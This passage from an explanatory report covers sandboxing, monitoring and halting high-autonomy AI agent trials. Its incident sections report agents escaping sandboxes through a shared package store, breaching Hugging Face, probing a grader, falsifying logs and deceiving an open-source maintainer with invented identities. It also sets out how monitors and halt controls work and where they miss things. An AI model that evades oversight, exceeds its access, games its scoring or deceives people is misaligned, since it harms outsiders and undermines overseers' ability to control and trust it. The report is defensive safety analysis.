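People will also want to raise a cap on steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A user's instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Novices' instructions led to about five actions and experts' to about twelve. If an action is roughly what Pan and colleagues count as a step, a cap of ten would stop the agent before it finished a typical expert's request, and experts are probably the people who can get the cap changed. A spending limit is harder to loosen if the payment service enforces it, as with the refund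 agent's daily limit.

### Fixed workflows

In a fixed workflow, developers set the order of the steps and the agent decides only how to do each one. Pan and colleagues found this design in 16 of their 20 case studies. One agent helps clinicians get insurance approval. It looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order.

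Restrictions make it harder for an agent to pursue the wrong goal, a problem Zhong and colleagues found in 76 of their 290 reports. Some agents deleted files that users had asked them to archive or rename. An agent is much less likely to make that mistake in a workflow with no deletion step.

The workflow can't handle a case its designers didn't foresee, so a person has to take over. It also needs upkeep, because a newer model can break a workflow that developers tuned to the old one. Some teams keep old models running for this reason.

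Fixed workflows probably stay restrictive longer than permission prompts, because a hurried user can't change a workflow with a click. They can still become less restrictive as developers add steps and leave the agent some discretion in each. Some systems in the case studies had more than 20 subtasks.

Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without a set path. The team allowed this only in a sandbox, with strict automated checks before any change reached production, which is close to the paired design.

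### Whether agents could handle more

Anthropic bases its claim that models can handle more autonomy than people give them partly on the gap between METR's five-hour estimate and the much shorter stretches that Claude Code works in practice. It calls this gap a "deployment overhang" and cites two other pieces of evidence for it. The longest working times rose steadily between October 2025 and January 2026, whereas one would expect jumps at new model releases if better models were the only cause. On the hardest tasks Anthropic's own staff gave Claude Code, the success rate also doubled between August and December while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

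This is fair evidence that short working times reflect users' habits as well as the model's limits, but weaker evidence that organisations should loosen their restrictions. METR's estimate is for tasks that the model completes half the time, in tests where failure has no real consequences. A company whose agent can reach customer accounts needs to know what happens when the agent fails. The companies that make this argument also sell agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and the chief executive of Microsoft make a similar argument.

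Use of full auto-approval roughly doubles as people gain experience, and this increase is just as hard to interpret. Experienced users may have learned what the agent does well, and some may just have changed a default setting they disliked. Experienced users still interrupt the agent, and the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

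Users may instead have stopped paying attention. According to Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers who granted more autonomy compensated with closer review or extra safeguards, and found none. These developers tended to review the remaining requests less closely.

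A company can't tell from usage logs whether users approve an agent's actions because they rightly trust it or because they have stopped checking, since the approvals look the same. It can find out by repeating Anthropic's experiment on its own staff. It would occasionally show reviewers the text of a dangerous request in place of a harmless one, without running the dangerous command, and count how many they refuse. If they refuse few, the company should plan as though no one reviewed dangerous actions.

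### Axos Bank

A company can also limit who experiments with agents. *Enterprises Contain AI Agents to Balance Risk, Reward* (Shittu, 2026) reports that Kevin Hearn, who runs consumer bank development at Axos, gave 300 employees access to an AI agent without a specific goal. Some wrote code with it, some used it to fix code, and others struggled to instruct it, so the quality of the code varied widely. Hearn cut the group to five to seven people, who test and refine an agent with the staff who will use it before the bank adopts it more widely. An employee with an idea takes it to Hearn, who may let them pursue it or give it to the team. The agents have no access to the outside world.

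According to OutSystems, Axos then widened use in three steps. The bank defined the authorised tools, gave developers ready-made workflows for daily tasks, and only then let the team build and deploy autonomous agents. OutSystems mentions the 300 employees only to warn that unguided access would lead to problems such as exposed intellectual property and rising costs. Shittu, who drew on a conference talk and an interview with Hearn, describes giving them that access as a mistake Hearn actually made.

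Neither account mentions a security incident or compares error rates before and after the change. OutSystems reports large productivity gains but attributes them to its platform and the agents built on it, so they aren't much evidence about the effect of the testing team's size. The case shows why a manager preferred a small group, but not that it worked better. A small group also has drawbacks, since seven people will run into fewer kinds of work than 300, and everyone else gets less practice at spotting an agent's mistakes.

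The bank BNY took the opposite approach. According to Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward*, it trained staff widely and let them build agents on its own platform before putting autonomous agents into core operations such as checking payments, and more than one in three staff have now built agents. Both banks chose the tools centrally, but BNY relied on the platform to keep its many builders within limits. That is reasonable for agents that summarise reports, but for high-autonomy trials, Axos's seven-person team is easier to manage because it can do all its testing in one sandbox.

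## Building and monitoring the sandbox

A sandbox for high-autonomy trials has to separate the agent from the machine that runs its code, the network, real credentials, real data and other runs. A gap in any one of these separations can let a trial do real damage. Someone also has to watch the trial and be able to stop it, because an agent can misuse access that the testers deliberately gave it.

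### Matching isolation to the test

UK AISI classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools the agent has and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the agent from escaping into or damaging the computer that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls which outside systems the agent can contact, including the internet.

A test can be strict on one axis and relaxed on another. An agent that answers questions with only a calculator runs no code of its own, so host isolation hardly matters. A coding agent runs whatever it writes, so it needs strong host isolation even when the task is routine. Tests of how well an agent can break into computers need the strictest settings on all three axes.

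The toolkit includes three pieces of software for different levels of risk. The easiest to start with sets up a few containers, which are lightweight isolated environments. Another simulates more complex systems and starts or stops containers as the test requires. The third runs virtual machines, which isolate more strongly, for high-risk tests. Under UK AISI's guidance, technical leads and a senior person responsible for the risk choose between them case by case. An assessor should ask who the senior person was and what they knew about the agent when they agreed to the choice.

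In Hawk, METR's evaluation platform, testers can assign different levels to different tasks in the same set. Under its strict setting, internet access needs an explicit exception, either for named sites or for everything. Web search that the model's provider runs on its own servers also needs one. This exception is easy to forget because disconnecting the sandbox from the internet doesn't block searches that run elsewhere.

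The invented shop's refund agent has a handful of tools and can't run code, so tooling isolation provides most of the protection. The agent reads messages from hostile strangers, which alone justifies giving it no route to the internet. If it is later allowed to write scripts to match payments with orders, the shop should move the trial from a container to a virtual machine.

### The five layers

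The first decision is whether to run the agent in a container or a virtual machine. A container has its own files and programs but shares the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, which puts another barrier between the agent's code and the host, but it uses more memory and takes longer to start. Prediction Guard (2026), a vendor with a commercial interest in the question, considers standard containers inadequate for code that agents write. UK AISI still offers containers and reserves virtual machines for high-risk tests, which seems reasonable for agents that can't run code.

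A virtual machine doesn't guarantee containment either. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company's attack-testing agents had escaped from hardened virtual machines. The host should therefore hold nothing the organisation would mind losing.

Builders also need to check whether each tool does its work inside the sandbox. In UK AISI's testing software, every tool call starts outside the sandbox, according to AISI's *Sandboxing* documentation. A tool that the shop's own developers wrote will do its work inside only if they built it that way, so an assessor should check each tool.

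The safest starting point for the sandbox's network is no connection at all. The builder then adds exceptions by name and writes down the reason for each. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a good standard: no single compromise of the agent's environment or a supporting service should open access to the internet or another internal network. Meeting this standard takes at least two independent barriers, such as the sandbox's own settings and a firewall that a different team controls.

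The shop runs imitation payment, courier and email services inside the sandbox. Emails to customers go to a mailbox that only testers read. The network blocks all other connections and logs each attempt, since forty refused connections during a simple refund would still be a finding about the agent.

Credentials need the same care, including those that nobody meant the agent to use. The imitation payment service accepts a key that works nowhere else and expires when the run ends. The model stays outside the sandbox, as does the key used to pay for it. The remaining credentials are those the sandbox itself uses, for example to download software or save logs. OpenAI reduced its "standing privileges" in August, meaning permissions that stay in force whether or not a task needs them. A simple check is to imagine that somebody published every credential in the sandbox. The builder should remove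 or restrict any credential that would then put something real at risk.

The shop can fill the sandbox with invented data or copies of real records. Copies contain oddities that nobody would think to invent, such as a customer with two accounts and one surname spelled three ways. But a leak of copied records harms real customers, and removing names often isn't enough to hide who they are. The shop can start with invented orders and add oddities by hand as staff remember them. It should keep the correct answers and the grading software outside the sandbox, or the trial may measure how well the agent finds them instead of how well it does the work. It should also keep the logs outside so the agent can't edit them.

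Last, the builder separates each run from the others. Every run starts from a fresh copy of the environment, which the testing software deletes after saving the logs. Separation is harder when runs share services, such as a store of software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how agents that the company meant to keep apart used a shared service to communicate. *Pacing model development* reports that OpenAI has since reconfigured its research environment to remove shared services that might be vulnerable.

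Separate runs also make the results easier to interpret. The shop wants to treat its 2,000 refund requests as 2,000 independent attempts. If one run can leave notes for the next, a single discovery could turn up in hundreds of runs, and the error rate would mean little. Where several agents work together in real use, the shop should put the whole team in one sandbox, separate from other teams.

An organisation already running trials may find that its sandbox fails some of these checks. After the July incident, OpenAI paused its most capable models in any research run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume. A smaller organisation can do the same in less time, and the review will probably reveal connections that nobody remembers approving.

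### How real to make it

The main choice in the build is how much of the real world to let in. There are roughly three options.

| Environment | What it reveals | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Offline replica | How the agent treats the services that the builders imitated, in conditions they can repeat | Little harm to outsiders while isolation holds, but surprises after promotion wherever the imitation was wrong |
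| Short list of permitted sites | How the agent handles real documents, downloads and delays on those sites | Damage or leaks through any permitted site that accepts input |
| Open internet | How the agent handles unfamiliar pages, real obstacles and hostile content | Harm to anyone online, which wiping the sandbox doesn't undo |

Besides being safer, an offline replica lets testers run the same request fifty times, change one thing and run it again. On a live website, the page may change between runs, so testers can't tell whether the agent or the site caused a different result. But the replica takes work to build and maintain. If the real payment service changes how it reports a time-out, someone has to notice and update the replica.

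Builders can make a replica more realistic with records of real work. To test a new monitoring system, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations from internal use in which an agent had misbehaved, then ran the agent in them again (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The original behaviour may not reappear, because a model's actions vary from one run to the next and the recreated environment is never quite the same. Even so, replaying last month's awkward refund requests, with new names and invented card numbers, would be a better test for the shop than another thousand tidy examples.

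A short list of permitted sites suits an agent that needs material that is impractical to copy, such as a large library of technical documentation. The length of the list matters less than what the agent can do on each site. An agent can read a page of courier prices without affecting anyone, but a site with a contact form, a comment box or file uploads lets it affect strangers and send them data. For each site, the builder should record what the agent could change and whether the owner knows about the trial. If the agent only needs to read, a saved copy of the pages is usually enough, and the trial can stay offline.

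Testing agents on the open internet reveals the most about them, but two leading developers have moved away from it. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for internal evaluations after its model submitted real forms. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports a similar decision about OpenAI's frontier (most capable) models. Both companies decided to disconnect even though they can spend far more on monitoring than a typical business. A business that wants to run unsupervised agents on the open internet should have to explain why its controls are better.

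Agents that do research or book travel will eventually need the live internet, so an offline trial can't answer every question about them. The remaining questions are better suited to restricted deployment, where the agent uses real websites but has little autonomy, because a person approves each form before the agent submits it. The offline trial tests long unsupervised runs. Neither arrangement shows how the agent would behave on the live internet during a long unsupervised run, so the organisation will lack that evidence when it decides whether to promote the agent.

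### OpenAI's rules of August and November 2026

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of how a developer contains and monitors its own trials. It tightened its rules after its agents broke into another company's systems in July and after it concluded in August that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capability in an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classifies a model as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

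The August rules require stronger sandboxes for any work that runs code written by a model. They also cover software that processes an agent's output and could be compromised by it. If the refund agent produces a spreadsheet and a grading program opens it, the grading program needs isolation as well. The strictest controls apply to work with Astra and to all cyber-related work. A significant amount of Astra work was still on hold when OpenAI announced the rules, because it had not yet moved to environments that met them.

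Monitoring under the August rules starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text a model produces at each step. They pass possible problems to more capable and more expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. By late October, the system had four automated layers before any person became involved, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Layering keeps costs down because the expensive investigators examine only what the detectors pass on, but a problem the detectors miss may never reach the later layers.

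OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule puts the burden of proof in the right place, because a team that had to prove danger before stopping a run would tend to let doubtful runs continue.

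The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers (inference means running a trained model to produce output). A similar system would add about £2,000 to a trial that used £10,000 of model time, though OpenAI says the figure varies substantially between types of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not disclose what share of its total compute is monitored, so outsiders cannot work out the total cost.

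The shop couldn't copy the whole system however much it spent, because it rents its model and has no access to the model's internal activity. It can monitor the agent's actions, the replies from its tools and any reasoning the provider makes available. It should therefore ask the provider what monitoring runs on its account and who receives the alerts.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* brought these rules together with later ones. A detailed Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages, from research through internal deployment to public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Research relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because OpenAI considers alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) too unreliable to prevent harm on its own at this stage. Frontier models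 have no live internet access during training. A sandbox restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the whole cluster of machines cuts it off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep testing these barriers.

Much of this isolation ends once staff start using a model for real work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI acknowledges a large change in risk at this point, and relies more on alignment, automated checks and monitoring. The review before internal deployment therefore matters at least as much as the review before public release.

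OpenAI's reasons for stricter control during research apply to other companies' trials to different degrees. One reason is that a model in development may not have finished its safety training, whereas the shop rents a finished model. Another is that researchers use larger set-ups than most customers do, including one in which 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. The last reason is that training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody looks at individually, which is also true of any high-autonomy trial, including the shop's.

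A company can also copy the safety paperwork proposed for frontier developers. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. It treats a full safety case, of the kind the aviation industry uses, as a long-term aim. For the shop, two pages would be enough to list the five layers, every exception with its reason, the latest test of the monitor and the names of the people who can stop a run. A contractor that hosts the trial should fill in the same two pages. OpenAI promised to give its outside testing partners recommended security controls for high-risk tests, presumably because a weak sandbox at a partner would undo OpenAI's work on its own sandbox.

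### Watching whole runs

Many safety controls check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions, asking a person about sensitive ones and allowing the rest. This works for short tasks, but in a run that lasts hours or days, every step can look acceptable while the whole sequence produces a result nobody would have approved.

Suppose the refund agent pays one customer £30 fifteen times in a day, for fifteen different orders. Each payment is under the £40 limit and each order exists, so a check on individual payments approves all fifteen. If the claims are false, the shop loses £450. A limit per customer will catch this pattern, but somebody has to think of it first. A monitor that reads the whole run may also catch patterns nobody has thought of, because it compares what the agent has done so far with what the user asked for.

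OpenAI found such a sequence during limited internal use of a model it had built to work for very long periods. The model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its task, and kept trying after a control blocked its first attempt. The company suspended access and built a monitor that checks the whole run for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who lets the agent continue if the alarm was false.

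In the replays, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It gave no numbers, and its standard for low severity is lenient. In one missed case, the agent explored other machines without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into some that belonged to other employees. A bank would probably rate that as more severe. The shop should define its severity levels before the trial, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

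Whole-run monitoring doesn't replace checks on single actions. A monitor often needs several steps to detect a pattern, and by then the agent may have done something that can't be undone. A check on a single payment happens before any money moves. The shop needs the payment service to refuse an oversized refund immediately, and it needs a monitor to detect when the agent starts splitting large refunds into small ones.

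Both kinds of check depend on the records. The log should contain the original instructions, each action with its time, each tool's reply, any reasoning the model exposes and every refused attempt. The original instructions matter more as runs get longer. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and a monitor that reads only the last hour may not have the instructions to compare the agent's behaviour with. Isolation doesn't make up for an incomplete log. In an example from Prediction Guard, an agent uses an approved database tool to return an entire customer table over a permitted connection, and the sandbox raises no alarm because the agent has stayed within its permissions.

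Testers should measure how much the monitor catches before they rely on it. OpenAI runs its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. The shop can add 30 runs with known faults to a day's logs and count how many the monitor flags. Even if it flags all 30, the true miss rate for such faults could be nearly 10%, because a monitor with a 10% miss rate would still have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of catching them all. The shop should also count false alarms, because staff who receive twenty a day will start to dismiss them.

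It also needs to repeat this test whenever it changes the model. UK AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### How many actions fit into the response time

After the monitor surfaces a problem, the agent keeps working until somebody stops it. The number of further actions depends on how many agents are running, how fast they act and how long the response takes:

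actions = agents × actions per minute × (alert time + decision time + halt time)

Ten agents that each take two actions a minute could take about 1,210 actions in the 60 minutes and 35 seconds it may take to stop them. OpenAI's August rules allow up to 30 minutes for the alert and 30 more for the decision. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes a central system for stopping research work, gives 35 seconds from a decision to intervene until the model's output stops.

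| Response | Total time | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| All three limits used in full | 60 min 35 s | about 1,210 |
| Halt 30 seconds faster | 60 min 5 s | about 1,200 |
| Decision time halved | 45 min 35 s | about 910 |
| Agents paused at the alert, decision afterwards | 30 min 35 s | about 610 |

Halving the decision time prevents 300 actions, while cutting 30 seconds from the halt prevents ten. An organisation with a limited budget should therefore spend first on faster alerts and decisions.

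The alert and decision times date from August and the halt time from November, so the figures may not describe one system. OpenAI may have sped up its alerts in between, and many alerts will arrive well before the limit. But the August times are measured from when the monitoring system surfaces the activity, so the sum leaves out anything the agents did before that. The sum also treats all actions alike, though a single one can do more harm than the other 1,209.

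One real case suggests that the decision can take much longer than planned. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitors detected unauthorised internet access by an agent in training within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. According to 日本時事新聞, staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. The ten agents above would take about 3,000 actions in that time. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff took far longer than it allowed. Fast detection makes it more likely that the delay lay in deciding what to do.

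The last row of the table avoids this problem, because the agents are already idle while people decide. But false alarms then interrupt useful work, and OpenAI has had to tune its long-run monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions. These interruptions matter little in a sandboxed trial, because no customer is waiting. The shop can pause a run at every serious alert and let a tester resume it in the morning. In everyday use, where a false alarm might hold up every refund, the shop could pause only payments and let the agent keep working on drafts. OpenAI now stops work automatically in one case, when its monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet.

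The time it takes to halt agents matters more in very large trials. At the same pace, 10,000 agents would take about 11,700 actions in 35 seconds. OpenAI attributes the delay to a cache, which temporarily stores the permissions that the system checks before it lets a model produce output. The company is working to eliminate the delay.

Two features of Control Room are worth copying at any scale. It stops the model where output is generated, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. It also stops output if Control Room itself fails. The shop can do something similar by routing all of the agent's requests to the model through one gateway that testers can close and that blocks requests if it fails.

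Closing the gateway doesn't stop scripts that the agent has already started, which can keep running without further output from the model. The people on call therefore need a second control that freezes the whole sandbox, to stop such scripts and preserve the evidence. They should practise using both controls before the first long run, and time themselves from the alert to the last action in the log.

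## When trials have reached real systems and people

In July 2026, agents being tested at UK AISI and OpenAI acted against people and companies that had no part in the tests. UK AISI had given its agents internet access, while OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment meant to block it. Both organisations employ specialists in testing dangerous models, so a business with less experience could easily make the same mistakes.

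### UK AISI's cyber test

UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practice attacks. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data, called a flag. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute tested seven models over 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems.

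The testers had given the agents open internet access, mainly to download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity. UK AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, and both settings were common among evaluators.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source software project, where anyone can propose changes and maintainers decide which to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, then invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent deceptive messages to other people and tried to plant instructions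 for other AI systems to follow.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and a single GPT-5.6 Sol run took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. That share, about a fifth, isn't a reliable failure rate because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with directions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

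UK AISI discovered this on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The behaviour had started up to three days earlier, and nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran.

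People outside the institute prevented the worst outcomes. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it, and a member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledges some limited effects. GitHub, where most of this took place, helped remove what the agents had left behind. The maintainer still had to fend off a campaign of deception from a government test they had never agreed to join. UK AISI concedes that in several cases worse outcomes were only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance.

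### Why the agents went beyond the task

Errors in the prompt were part of the cause. In some runs, they led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within its intended scope. UK AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. But some agents behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed, so fixing the tasks would have solved only part of the problem.

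The testers also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, an instruction that wasn't clearly needed with earlier models. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for those models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic at first called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. Later in August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said that the model was intentionally run without cyber safeguards and that the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Both points are true, and UK AISI had already made them itself. They explain how the agent could reach a stranger, but not why it deceived one, since nobody had instructed it to. Outside tests,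 Anthropic also supplies Mythos 5 to invited partners for defensive security work without the classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

A more sympathetic explanation is that the agent thought its targets were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using simulated replicas of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

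The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Likewise, if the online shop's refund agent pays a false claim, the shop should count the payment as an error even if the agent wrote in its log that the customer was probably invented.

### What UK AISI changed

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most testing after a first phase of security work, supported by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments.

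The change to internet access is the easiest to copy. UK AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, but its cyber ranges allowed open access by default. Testers must now justify access each time. The institute also committed to checking that an agent can solve each task by the intended route, which would have exposed the faulty prompts.

It also scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour that it might have missed, according to iTnews. An organisation that finds one break-out should do this before it restarts anything, because the run that triggered the alert may not have been the first to break out.

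In a follow-up, AISI (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That is the right standard for any high-autonomy trial, since testers run the trial to find out how the agent will behave.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. The OpenAI agents that attacked it were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The usual cyber safeguards were off, as they were at UK AISI.

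The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared store of software packages to install tools. They used this store to leave messages for one another and, from 8 July, exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get online.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part.

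Together, the hundreds of agents achieved things that none could have achieved alone, so testing a single agent would not have revealed what the group could do. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Some agents put their own task at risk by running experiments to gather information for the rest.

According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code in Hugging Face's live systems, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They went from their first foothold to broad control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also entered an account at another company and used it to store material for the attack.

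The apparent motive was to pass the test. METR found that within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But the agents assumed in their reasoning that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore tried to learn how the scorer worked, which METR concludes was the main purpose of the attack. As far as METR understands, OpenAI never implemented such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

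OpenAI puts more weight on ordinary cheating. It says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks and went looking for them. METR's explanation seems better supported, because the agents already had the flags and many of their tasks probably had no solution to steal. However, there was far too much material for three people to read, so METR left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

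On either account, broken tasks caused much of the harm. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they also were to join the board.

The agents also tried to falsify their records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. These findings are hard to reconcile unless METR and OpenAI are describing different records, so an assessor should ask any developer which copy of the log the agent could alter.

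### Two months of warnings

Signs of trouble appeared at OpenAI from early May, during ordinary tasks. On 8 May, an agent in a training run was completing a spreadsheet but couldn't open the linked files because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. It tried and failed to reach them by breaking through the package store. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a data file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the store. Around then, an internal team saw some of the messages and some of the forbidden access.

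On 27 June a security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity put the store out of service. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it, and they shut it down and blocked the flaws they knew about. OpenAI resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents found a new way out the next day.

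Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. That could explain the failure to act in May, when separate teams held the evidence. The 27 June decision is harder to defend because the responders had already connected the intrusion to a test that was still running.

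A rule that staff must end a run whenever they find an agent outside its boundary would have helped, because nobody on call would have had to judge at short notice whether the behaviour was serious. The rule might not have prevented the attack in July, since OpenAI would probably have tested the same model again, but someone senior would at least have had to approve the restart.

This sequence rests on OpenAI's word. The May training incidents and the company's own investigation were outside METR's remit.

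OpenAI also failed to notice the attack on Hugging Face as it happened. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI acted only after an alert on 19 July about a different set of actions, against its own infrastructure. The next day, investigators linked those actions to the Hugging Face attack, told Hugging Face and stopped the test. That same day, OpenAI made stronger sandboxes compulsory in that research environment and initially blocked all outbound network access from it. By 25 July, OpenAI had halted all training and use of the research model.

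For at least four days, Hugging Face knew about the attack but not whose agents had carried it out. A trial plan should name the person who will inform outsiders and set a deadline, because the people affected may need to change passwords or check records long before the investigation ends.

### Different failures need different repairs

The agents in UK AISI's trial did not try to break out of their sandbox, because the testers had already given them internet access. Limiting that access to a short list of permitted sites might have prevented most of the incident, whereas stronger virtual machines would have made no difference. OpenAI had already cut off direct internet access, but it needed another barrier behind the package store in case the store failed. Neither fix would help if staff saw a warning and let the run continue.

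Testers can also grant access without knowing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cyber tests, all built by the same partner. The prompts described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left the tests connected. A tester can catch this mistake in a minute by trying to open an outside web page from inside the sandbox before each trial.

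Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some material, and the fourth case, from January, was discovered only in August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

| Incident | How agents reached outsiders | Who noticed first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Internet access that the testers had granted | UK AISI's security team | Up to three days |
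| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Flaws in a shared service | Hugging Face | OpenAI's decisive alert came 11 days after agents first got online |
| Anthropic's January case | A configuration mistake | Anthropic staff, while collecting transcripts for METR | About seven months |

In each case the testers learned of the behaviour after an agent had reached an outsider. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the labs tightened restrictions quickly after the summer's incidents, but their ability to detect a loss of control still lags behind what the models can do. The delays in the table fit that argument. A small company with no security team should expect detection to take longer, and should rely mainly on giving its agents no way to reach anything outside the sandbox.

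### Whether trials are the more dangerous half

These incidents support a serious objection to the paired design. An organisation that adopts it to be careful could cause more harm through its trials than through everyday use. In restricted deployment, an agent has narrow permissions and a person nearby, whereas in the trials, testers removed safeguards, set very hard goals and let agents work for days, and strangers had to deal with the results.

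In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had made a related argument, criticising safety policies that concentrate on testing a model before its public release. Such testing suits products like cars, which mainly endanger their buyers. But a powerful model can endanger the public while only its developer has it, because someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. The main model in the Hugging Face attack is a clear example, as OpenAI never planned to release it.

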